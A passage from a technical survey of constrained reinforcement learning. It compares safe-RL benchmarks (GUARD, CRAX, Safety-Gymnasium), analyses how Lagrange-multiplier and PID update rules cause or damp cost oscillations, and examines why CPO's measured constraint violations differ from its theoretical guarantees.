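*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds every algorithm on TRPO, with the same networks and trust region of 0.02. This isolates how each algorithm handles cost, but it excludes PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP. Its nine robots include two arms, a drone and several walkers. They travel to goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area. The hazards are fixed or move slowly towards the robot. The published results cover 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, with two seeds each.

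TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a lower cost than CPO on 39 of the 45 tasks and a lower return on 43. It was also safer during training, with a lower cost rate on 38 tasks and a higher one on 2. Two seeds are too few to rank the algorithms on any single task, but a lower cost on 39 of 45 is very unlikely to be chance. Four of the six exceptions involve the drone, which incurred little cost even under unconstrained TRPO.

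The difference was small for a simple robot and large for a walking one, as in these two Goal tasks with fixed hazards.

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: cost | Ant: return | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 | 7.5 | 59.4 | 8.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| CPO | 25.9 | 3.2 | 60.2 | 8.1 |
| PCPO | 24.9 | 3.7 | 60.4 | 8.9 |

CPO and PCPO behaved as if unconstrained on the ant. In the 2019 tests, too, CPO did worst on the legged robot, Doggo.

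In the GUARD benchmark, Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every algorithm. Cost can never be below that limit, so Slater's condition, which the zero-duality-gap theorem requires, fails, and TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can rise but never fall. Near the end of training, the penalty reflects all the cost since the beginning, so some loss of return is almost inevitable. GUARD therefore shows which algorithm reduces cost more, but it is weaker evidence about which one can hold cost at a chosen level.

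Zhao and colleagues develop constrained algorithms too, but they left their own out of the comparison.

### More steps and more seeds

The newest of these benchmarks, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs the simulator and the training together on a graphics processor. Its measured peak speeds were 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Each run used a cost limit of 25 and lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as OmniSafe's runs. Each result is an average over ten seeds.

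The eight tasks each have three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 environments. Three tasks involve navigation: reaching goals, circling a point and pushing a block. In the other five, a humanoid obeys a speed limit, a humanoid crouches under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps around danger zones, a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the ground, and an arm reaches for a target between hazards. Higher levels add hazards or tighten the restriction. For example, each level forbids one more of the spider's feet from touching the ground.

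A "win" in the table is the highest return among the algorithms whose cost was below 25.

| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Environments within limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 1 | 25% |

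Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian, so CRAX provides no evidence on how those two compare. The fixed-penalty version of PPO, which comes from an earlier benchmark by the same first author, did not perform especially well.

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, exceeding it only once, by 0.3 units. But it was often more cautious than necessary. Its cost was below 20 in 15 of the 24 environments, and it usually earned less than the best safe algorithm. At the middle level of Point Goal, it earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. Caution can't explain the whole gap. PPO earned only 30.0 even without a constraint, so it was evidently learning the task badly.

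Some of the other scores depend on very small differences. CRPO exceeded the limit in ten environments, but in five of them its cost was between 25.0 and 25.9. If a cost below 26 counted as safe, CRPO would have five wins, as many as FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian would have one, and P3O would still have eight. One of P3O's wins is the hardest spider task, where it earned 0.1 and every other algorithm within the limit earned 0.0. In three environments the limit hardly mattered, because unconstrained PPO met it.

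FOCOPS did very well on the navigation and arm tasks but barely learned to walk. At the first level of the walker's path task, it scored 877, while P3O scored 9,137. FOCOPS counts as safe there, but that may be because the robot hardly moved and so was unlikely to step on a hazard.

In CRAX, P3O's penalty responds to measured cost, so its success does not count against penalties of that kind. Its penalty coefficient works much like a multiplier, growing by 10% when the policy is over the limit and shrinking by 10% when it is under. The original P3O paper used no such feedback. FOCOPS also learns its multiplier from the measured cost. P3O's returns came with more violation during training. At the first level, it accumulated more than FOCOPS or either Lagrangian method on every task except Point Circle. On the humanoid with a speed limit, its average excess over the whole run was larger than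 the limit itself.

Another experiment ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the algorithm adapted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. The theory predicts this, since the best return is a concave function of the limit.

Scores for most CRAX tasks can't be compared with those from Safety-Gymnasium, because Tomilin and colleagues made the inherited tasks harder. The exception is the ant with a speed limit. They ran PPO-Lagrangian on this task in both systems, using OmniSafe's code for Safety-Gymnasium, and both runs reached a return close to 3,000 with costs oscillating around 25. The C-TRPO and CSPO papers report similar returns, so PPO-Lagrangian's results vary little between research groups, at least on this easy task.

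### How many seeds, and how large a clip

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results vary between seeds. They trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight first-level tasks and calculated the 95% confidence interval that fewer seeds would have given. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that.

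This roughly matches the statistical prediction. The usual 95% confidence interval extends t × s/√n to either side of the mean, where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation across seeds, and t is larger for small samples. That distance is 2.5s for three seeds and 1.2s for five, so adding two seeds roughly halves it if s stays the same.

With an interval of 40%, an algorithm that scores 10 is hard to tell from one that scores 15. The 2019 study used three seeds per task, Gronauer used four, and GUARD used two, so their conclusions about single tasks are weak, and only patterns that hold across many tasks deserve much trust. Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On Point Push and the arm task, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree. Even with 20 seeds, the hardest tasks still had intervals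 of about 30% because some runs never learned a useful policy.

The settings mattered even more. CRAX's main comparison uses a PPO clip of 0.3, taken from settings that other researchers had tuned for unconstrained walking. In a separate test with three seeds and 300 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip to 0.1, which discourages large policy changes. FOCOPS has no clip, so the table gives its result at its usual settings.

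| Task (first level) | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | P3O, clip 0.3 | P3O, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 34.0 | 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 28.9 | 116.4 | 112.9 |

On Point Push, the smaller clip more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return, making it much higher than FOCOPS's. The return of the version with PID control rose from 31.4 to 81.4. On the arm task, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from a third of FOCOPS's to nearly the same level. With the smaller clip, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed between 24.3 and 24.9 on all three tasks.

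Three seeds are too few for precise figures, particularly on Point Push, but a rise this large in three algorithms at once is unlikely to be chance. Tuning can also improve FOCOPS, as in a longer test where a weaker penalty on policy change raised its return on Point Push to 71.2, still below 81.

The clip is a PPO setting unrelated to cost, yet changing it almost erased the differences on Point Push between three ways of setting the penalty, which all then scored between 81 and 82. PPO-Lagrangian's two wins in the main comparison are therefore weak evidence about the value of a learned multiplier, since the underlying PPO was poorly tuned. The algorithms might rank quite differently in a full set of results with a clip of 0.1.

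### Physical robots and language models

Gronauer judged only the final policy, because engineers can train a robot in simulation and then deploy the finished policy. None of the algorithms he tested avoided violations throughout training. He suggests that on-policy algorithms like these, which learn only from data gathered by the current policy, may be unsuitable for a real robot that must meet its constraint while it learns.

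The amount of data needed is another obstacle. CRAX's spider chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, so 500 million steps would take a physical copy 289 days of walking. Off-policy algorithms can reduce the amount needed by storing old data and learning from it repeatedly. In 2020, Ha and colleagues developed a Lagrangian version of one such algorithm, SAC, in work on teaching a robot to walk in the real world. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on four simulated tasks. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four and earned 4,988 on the crouching humanoid, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian did better on Point Goal and on the ant with a speed limit, where SAC-Lagrangian used only 5.4 and 0.4 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed. Both algorithms had the full 500 million steps, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do with the much smaller amount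 of data a physical robot can collect.

Many real robots also rely on cameras, but most benchmark robots receive exact measurements of their joints and the distance to each hazard. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these measurements with small camera images, no algorithm, not even unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS all earned less reward than with exact measurements, and the constrained algorithms had more trouble meeting the limit.

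In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint for half of the steps and then switched to a constrained algorithm, so that constrained training would start from a policy that already performed the task. This improved results on the walker's path at the hardest level, but on the arm task every algorithm except FOCOPS was still over the limit at the end.

In language models, the constraint usually concerns harmful text. Several of the Safety-Gymnasium researchers also worked on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. It then fine-tunes the language model with PPO and a learned multiplier, so it is close to PPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues cite it as evidence that constrained reinforcement learning can make a model's output less toxic. The Safe RLHF experiments compared the learned multiplier with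 fixed, hand-chosen weights on the two scores, but not with CPO or its successors. Unlike a simulator, which detects every collision, a learned cost model can fail to recognize a harmful answer, so a language model could satisfy the limit while still producing harmful text.

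## Experiments on how the penalty is set

Most of the comparisons so far are between whole algorithms, so a difference in score may come from the optimizer, its settings or the code. A few studies keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only the rule for the multiplier λ. They address a known weakness of the usual rule, which changes λ in proportion to the latest excess cost and tends to make the cost swing back and forth across the limit.

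### Why the cost oscillates

Under the usual rule, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of every excess so far, except that it cannot fall below zero. It therefore rises as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. By then λ is too high, and it falls only while the cost is under the limit. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, attribute the oscillations to repeated cycles of this kind, in which λ changes first too little and then too much.

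The earlier robot with an aggressiveness setting x shows the mechanism exactly. Its return is 40x − 20x², its cost is 60x and its limit is 25, so the best setting is x = 5/12 and the right multiplier is 7/18. Suppose x follows the slope of the penalized return and λ changes at α times the excess cost:

dx/dt = 40 − 40x − 60λ

dλ/dt = α(60x − 25).

Differentiating the first equation gives d²x/dt² = −40 dx/dt − 60 dλ/dt. Substituting the second then removes λ:

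d²x/dt² + 40 dx/dt + 3600α(x − 5/12) = 0.

This equation describes a weight on a spring with stiffness 3600α, friction coefficient 40 and rest position x = 5/12. When α is above 1/9, the spring is strong enough relative to the friction that x overshoots 5/12 and oscillates around it.

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general version in the 1980s, for a network that minimizes a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. With the rate α included, it is

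d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The friction A consists of second derivatives, so it comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr proved that x settles on the constraint if x and λ stay bounded and A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. These conditions are not guaranteed for neural-network policies. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, which had a linear objective, the oscillations never died down.

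Training takes finite steps, which can make matters worse. With a policy step of 0.01, each update of the robot's setting is

x ← x + 0.01(40 − 40x − 60λ), λ ← λ + η(60x − 25),

where both right-hand sides use the old values. The table starts with λ at its correct value and x slightly too high, at a cost of 30.

| Rule for λ | Start | After 2 updates | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
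| η = 0.005 | 30 | 25.9 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| η = 0.02 | 30 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 17.2 | 0.1 |
| η = 0.02, plus 0.02 × (cost − 25) | 30 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 |

At the lower rate, the cost swings above and below 25 with a period of about 14 updates, and each full swing is about a sixth the size of the one before. At the higher rate, the swings grow until λ reaches zero, and the cost then cycles between 0 and about 45 every eight updates. Solutions of the continuous equation always settle because its friction is positive. The delay between measuring a cost and acting on it causes the instability, which begins at a rate of about 0.011 for this robot.

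The last row adds a term to λ that depends only on the current excess. In the continuous equation, this raises the friction from 40 to 112 and leaves the spring unchanged. The term shrinks as soon as the cost falls, so the penalty decreases before the policy reaches the limit. But with η at 0.02, a coefficient above about 0.054 on this term makes the cost unstable again.

The two coefficients in the last row are equal, so the extra term has the same effect as updating λ before the policy instead of after it. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend this order, which adds no computation. Implementations with the same η can therefore behave quite differently if some update λ first and others update the policy first.

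Standard ways to speed up gradient methods don't solve the problem. Momentum keeps λ moving in its previous direction, which can make the overshoot worse. Sohrabi and colleagues tested several momentum methods and Adam on a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers. Even with the best settings from a grid search, only their own rule, which adds a smoothed version of the current excess, reached those multipliers. The test did not involve reinforcement learning, where costs are much noisier.

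### PID control

Engineers have long used the same correction in thermostats and motors. A PID controller combines a proportional term, which depends on the current error, an integral term, which depends on the accumulated error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. The usual rule for λ has only the integral term. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the other two:

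λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The accumulated excess cannot fall below zero, and a decrease in cost counts as no change. K_I takes the place of η, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual rule.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 32 to 35, and the accumulated excess is 60. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.2, the multiplier λ is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. If the cost then drops to 30, the terms become 0.5, 0.65 and 0, and λ falls to 1.15. With the integral term alone, λ would have risen from 0.60 to 0.65 even though the cost was falling.

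Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. The cost limit was 25 for PointGoal at level 1, 50 for CarButton at level 1 and DoggoGoal at level 2, and 200 for DoggoButton at level 1. They tried five values of K_I from 0.0001 to 1, each with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Doggo earned substantial rewards, unlike in the 2019 study, but with looser cost limits and a network with memory.

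The usual rule made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the tasks. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation over training in all four tasks, at every K_I below 0.1. Stooke and colleagues plot the totals only on logarithmic scales, so no single percentage is available for the reduction. On DoggoGoal, most of the oscillation shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The choice of K_I therefore mattered much less than under the usual rule.

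This is stronger evidence than most experiments by a method's inventors provide, because the baseline was tested with the same five learning rates, which spanned a factor of 10,000. On DoggoGoal, the baseline did not match the proportional term's combination of high return and low violation at any of the five rates. However, the new rule had twice as many settings in the grid, because K_P took two nonzero values.

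Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations in cost, which is unexpected given the robot example, but it made the multiplier fluctuate wildly. On DoggoButton with K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes, and the agent ended with a lower return than with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term. When the multiplier jumps, the agent learns only about cost in many updates, instead of learning about reward in every update as it can with a steady multiplier.

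The derivative term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. On DoggoButton, it removed the overshoot that remained under both the usual rule and the version with a proportional term. In two other tests, the limit rose partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal and from 50 to 100 on CarButton. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually to its new level, which would give someone watching a real robot more time to intervene. The term also responds to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measured cost and compared it with its value 15 updates earlier.

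### Units and learning rates

A good setting for one task may be useless for another because λ depends on the units of reward. Multiplying the return of the robot above by ten would not change its best behavior, but it would raise the right multiplier from 0.39 to 3.9. Training would follow the same course only if the starting value of λ and all three coefficients were also ten times larger.

Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

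‖gradient of return‖ / ‖gradient of cost‖.

Reward and cost then have equal influence on the policy when λ is 1, whatever their units, so 1 is a natural starting value for λ. The researchers tested the scaling on PointGoal with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The costs and returns of the three runs followed very different courses without the scaling but were nearly identical with it.

Other researchers have also had trouble with the learning rate. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that oscillations in λ visibly disturbed the training of two Lagrangian methods, on a car with a speed limit and in a driving simulator. The paper's method uses a fixed penalty factor instead, and its learning curves were almost identical for every factor that was large enough.

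PID control adds more settings to tune. In their tuning advice for Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues warn that λ oscillates if K_P is too large and responds slowly if it is too small, and that a large K_D makes λ oversensitive to noise. They also associate a high learning rate with excessive oscillation, but on DoggoGoal the swings in cost shrank as the rate rose. Both can happen. In the robot example, a higher rate is harmful when λ changes after the policy, but much less harmful when λ changes first.

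PID control has not improved results in every experiment. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in more environments without PID control than with it.

### Links to penalties, and newer rules

The proportional term is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian, an older method that adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier term. Achiam shows in his thesis that the slope of the penalty (K_P/2) × excess² is K_P × excess times the slope of the cost, so the policy moves exactly as it would if λ were larger by K_P × excess. Platt and Barr had used such a penalty to stop the endless oscillations in their example, and any penalty strength from 0.02 to 2 worked.

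Achiam's argument assumes continuous time. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) proved a version for discrete gradient steps in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. With a large enough K_P, the combined rule can converge to every well-behaved local solution of a constrained problem, including some that the usual rule cannot reach. They also proved that a larger K_P reduces oscillation but can make the optimization badly conditioned, so that different directions need very different step sizes.

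Their equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step between changes in λ. PPO takes many steps on each batch, and TRPO uses second derivatives, so the result does not cover PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian with PID control. In these cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly.

Two rules from 2026 aim to reduce the tuning that PID control needs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID coefficients rarely transfer between tasks. Their rule starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the cost limit, which avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than λ, and cancels that part.

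The new rule is still a weighted sum of the gap between cost and target, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change, with a correction for the target's movement. The moving target is therefore the main structural addition to PID control. On OmniSafe's tasks, the largest reductions Zhang and colleagues report are 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, though a lower average cost is not in itself an improvement.

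Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the gradual adjustment of λ. They start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimizes L switches from zero to its largest allowed value when the cost rises above the limit.

Their rule, SDLA, replaces the switch with a smooth response. Between its lower and upper bounds, the multiplier satisfies

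λ = β(c + m − d),

where c is the batch's average cost and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. Because m is usually well above zero, the penalty can begin before the average cost reaches the limit. The algorithm solves for λ afresh from each batch, so it has no learning rate for λ and nothing accumulates.

But the designer has to choose β, and the right value depends on the optimal multiplier. In the robot example, every episode of a given policy has the same cost, so c and m are equal. The cost settles at 25 only if β is 7/18 divided by 25, or about 0.016. With twice that value it settles at 19.7, and with half at 32.3. An accumulating rule would eventually correct such an error. Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches the constrained optimum in a simplified setting when β matches the optimal multiplier in this way, but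 in practice they choose β by experiment.

In those experiments, PPO with SDLA scored higher than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks that agents see through a first-person camera, and met the cost limit in all six. The result is notable for the complete system, but a comparison with people cannot isolate the effect of the rule for λ.

### Trade-off curves from fixed multipliers

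Tests of a new rule usually compare it with older rules at a single cost limit. Spoor and colleagues (October 2025, revised March 2026) first measured what PPO could achieve with the multiplier λ held constant. Four of their eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks were navigation tasks for the Point robot, and the other four were walking tasks with speed limits. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, whereas the 2017 test of fixed penalties used only three.

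They then ran the usual rule, PID control and the best fixed multiplier at two limits per task: 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for the walkers. Each setting used ten seeds and 35 million steps. The total came to 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

Plotting return against cost for the fixed multipliers gives a trade-off curve for each task, whose slope is the return gained per extra unit of allowed cost. On PointCircle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so loosening the limit beyond 20 gains little. On PointButton, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steeper again.

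Hopper's curve can't be the true trade-off between return and cost, because the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so the true curve never gets steeper as cost increases. On the flat stretch, mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one should give a higher return at the same cost than the single policies PPO found, unless the bend is an artifact of noise and smoothing. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing caused some of the other irregularities.

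The best fixed multiplier varied widely, even with Stooke and colleagues' gradient scaling. At a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 on PointPush to 4.33 on PointButton. On PointGoal, it was 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. A designer who copied a multiplier from another task or limit could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Different winners at different limits

The table gives returns for four of the eight tasks, with costs in parentheses.

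| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ | Usual rule | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
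| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

The winner of each comparison is the method with the highest return among those within the cost limit. The usual rule won 7 of the 16 comparisons, PID control won 6 and the fixed multiplier won 2. No method won on PointGoal at a limit of 25, because all three average costs were too high. Two of them were over by only about half a unit and would have met a limit of 26. Only Walker2d had the same winner at both limits. On the navigation tasks, the usual rule won three of the four comparisons at a limit of 10 and none at 25, where PID control won three.

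The PointGoal results at a cost limit of 10 show why return alone is a poor guide. PID control's return was more than three times that of the usual rule, but its cost was almost three times the limit. At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier had a slightly higher return and a slightly lower cost than PID control had at 10. PID control's higher return therefore reflected a different point on much the same trade-off curve, rather than a better way to do the task within the limit of 10.

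Some results reflect failures of training more than the choice of rule. Both adaptive rules produced lower returns on Ant at a limit of 400 than at 25, although every policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. The fixed multiplier's average return of −2,602 had a standard deviation of 6,697 across seeds, so some runs must have failed badly. On Hopper, the usual rule produced the same return at both limits, while its cost rose from 24.5 to 358, which fits the flat stretch of the curve.

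The fixed multiplier missed the limit in 7 of the 16 comparisons, even though finding it took 250 training runs per task. PID control also missed in 7, while the usual rule missed in 4 and never by more than 3 units. A fixed multiplier cannot adjust when a run's cost is above or below the earlier average.

### What one PID setting can show

Spoor and colleagues tested PID control with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and no derivative term (K_D = 0). They describe this as the most common configuration in practice and acknowledge that a wider search would reveal more about the method. The usual rule had a learning rate of 0.035, 350 times K_I.

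The proportional term had almost no effect at this setting because, when K_P equals K_I, it adds only as much to λ as one more integral update would. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. Even after adjusting for their division of costs by ten, their proportional terms were at least 250 times as strong. The experiment therefore mostly compares a fast version of the usual rule with a very slow one.

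The difference in speed can explain why PID control missed the limit of 10 on PointGoal. At that limit, the multiplier had to rise from its starting value of 1 to about 4.67. PID control ended with a cost 17.5 above the limit. An excess of that size adds 0.61 to the multiplier per update under the usual rule, but only 0.00175 to the integral term under the PID rule. At that rate the rise would take about 2,100 updates, and a run had 1,750. Even at a constant cost of 50, it would take more than 900. PID control also exceeded the limit of 10 on PointButton and PointPush, where the best multipliers were 7.95 and 2.24. It met the limit on PointCircle, where the best multiplier was 1.07.

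The results indicate what to expect from these settings, and they show that rankings at one limit may not hold at another. They are not evidence against the damping that Stooke and colleagues measured with much larger coefficients. They do not show how the usual rule would perform at other learning rates, since it was also tested at only one.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing Lagrangian methods at several limits per task, chosen from both steep and flat parts of the trade-off curve. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal, 50 and 150 for PointButton, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. None of these is 25, the limit in most of the benchmarks described earlier.

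## Why measured violations differ from the guarantees

CPO's worst-case bound is generally loose enough to allow the violations measured in benchmarks. The violations are still puzzling, because each ordinary CPO update chooses a policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, and because methods that learn a multiplier λ have often kept the measured cost within the limit on the same tasks.

Measured violations could differ from the guarantees because of mathematical approximations, noisy data, or a difference between the cost in the proofs and the cost in the benchmarks. CPO may also be unable to correct an error that it repeats at every update. An algorithm that holds the average cost exactly at the limit will still have episodes that exceed it.

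### The linear and quadratic approximations

CPO approximates the surrogates as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) measured how accurate these approximations are in an algorithm that also uses them.

SB-TRPO is for tasks in which any unsafe step counts as a failure, so it has no adjustable cost limit. Each update must reduce cost by at least a fraction β of the largest reduction available in the trust region. The algorithm computes two TRPO steps, one to raise return and one to lower cost, and mixes them with just enough of the cost step to reach the required reduction.

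In the earlier two-parameter example, δ was 0.01 and the gradients were (30, 40) for return and (0, 50) for cost, so the cost step lowers the predicted cost by 7.1. With β at 0.75, the value in the main experiments, SB-TRPO has to lower it by 5.3. A mixture of 14% reward step and 86% cost step does this but lowers the return by 3.9. The best step with the same cost reduction would lower the return by only 1.4, but finding it requires a calculation that Wagner and colleagues consider numerically fragile.

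Histograms of the relative prediction errors show that the predicted cost reductions were accurate. The other two predictions erred on the side of caution. The predicted gains in return were too low, and the predicted KL divergences were too high, which made the trust region stricter than necessary.

This is evidence that the linear and quadratic approximations did not cause CPO's violations, although CPO takes different steps. But Wagner and colleagues calculated the "actual" changes from the same batch of data as the predictions, so they compared the linear approximation with the full surrogate, not with the cost of running the new policy. Their test would not detect a surrogate that missed the falls from the balcony in the earlier example. So Achiam's conjecture that the surrogate itself caused the 2019 violations remains open.

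In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied details of TRPO and PPO that appear only in the code or that papers mention in passing. These details accounted for most of PPO's reward advantage over TRPO and fundamentally changed how the algorithms behaved. A theorem about the core algorithm may therefore poorly describe the program that produced a benchmark score. CPO's results fit this pattern, since its navigation costs were much lower with SafePO than with OpenAI's code.

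### Noise in the estimated costs

The proofs assume exact costs and advantages, but the algorithms estimate them from a small number of episodes. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 16 episodes per update for the Goal tasks and 40 for the Circle tasks.

Rare costs are harder to estimate. Tangri and Calliess analyze the relative variance of an estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value. For an event that happens in a fraction p of episodes, the relative variance over N episodes is about 1/(pN) when p is small. With 16 episodes, the typical error is a quarter of the true value when p is 0.5 and about 1.75 times the true value when p is 0.02. Under their assumptions, the estimated gradient of the probability gets noisier at the same rate. They confirmed the trend on a small grid with icy tiles, where the noise in both estimates grew as the permitted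 probability shrank.

Such noise can make the estimated gradient point in a different direction from the true one. According to Tangri and Calliess, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) identified this error in experiments as a reason policy gradient methods fail. The problem also gets worse as an agent gets safer. Ray and colleagues note that algorithms that don't store old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

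Wagner and colleagues found that the choice of estimator affects how safe the trained policy is. One version of SB-TRPO estimated advantages from recorded rewards and costs alone, and another also used value networks. On CarGoal, with β at 0.75 for both, the first version completed 66% of episodes without an unsafe step and the second 40%. The second earned more reward, and raising its β to 0.8 increased its share of safe episodes to 62%. The estimator therefore shifted the balance between reward and cost, and a designer could not have known this from the theorem.

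Noise in the cost gradient can consistently push the cost up rather than scatter it around the limit. Suppose the two-parameter example has a third parameter that affects neither return nor cost, and noise gives the estimated cost gradient a false component of 50 in that parameter. At a cost of exactly 25, CPO takes the best step with no predicted increase in cost. That step raises the second parameter by 0.069, which adds 3.4 to the true cost, and lowers the third by 0.069, which subtracts 3.4 from the predicted cost only. The predicted change is zero, but the true cost rises to 28.4. The line search can't detect the error because it uses the same batch.

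The same thing happens with a new batch and new noise if the gradients for return and cost point partly in the same direction, which they usually do when the limit matters. In a network with thousands of parameters, most random noise is unrelated to either gradient, so the third parameter represents nearly all of the network's parameters. Wagner and colleagues could not have seen this kind of error in their histograms, because their predicted and actual changes contained the same noise.

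### Discounted cost and total cost

CPO's theorem applies to discounted cost, but Ray and colleagues set their limit on the undiscounted total over an episode, and later benchmarks did the same. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the start of an episode counts as 1, one at step 100 counts as 0.37, and one at step 500 counts as 0.007. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe on every step after that has a discounted cost just under 25 and a total cost of 862.

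Most policies spread their costs more evenly. If a robot is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps, its total cost over 1,000 steps is 25 and its discounted cost is about 2.5. A program that measures the excess as a total but computes the cost gradient from discounted advantages would then mix two scales that differ by a factor of ten. If the total cost were 10 under the limit, the program could accept a step predicted to raise the discounted cost by 10, or the total by about 100. If the total were 10 over, it would require a reduction ten times too large. These errors should produce swings in cost, limited by the trust region, more than a steady excess. Whether they occur depends on how the code scales the two quantities.

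When the cost limit is zero, it doesn't matter whether the limit applies to the discounted or the total cost, because costs are never negative and so one is zero only if the other is. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments with this limit, CPO still took an unsafe step in 7% to 23% of episodes on four navigation tasks. Discounting therefore can't be the whole explanation for the violations, though it still affects the gradients.

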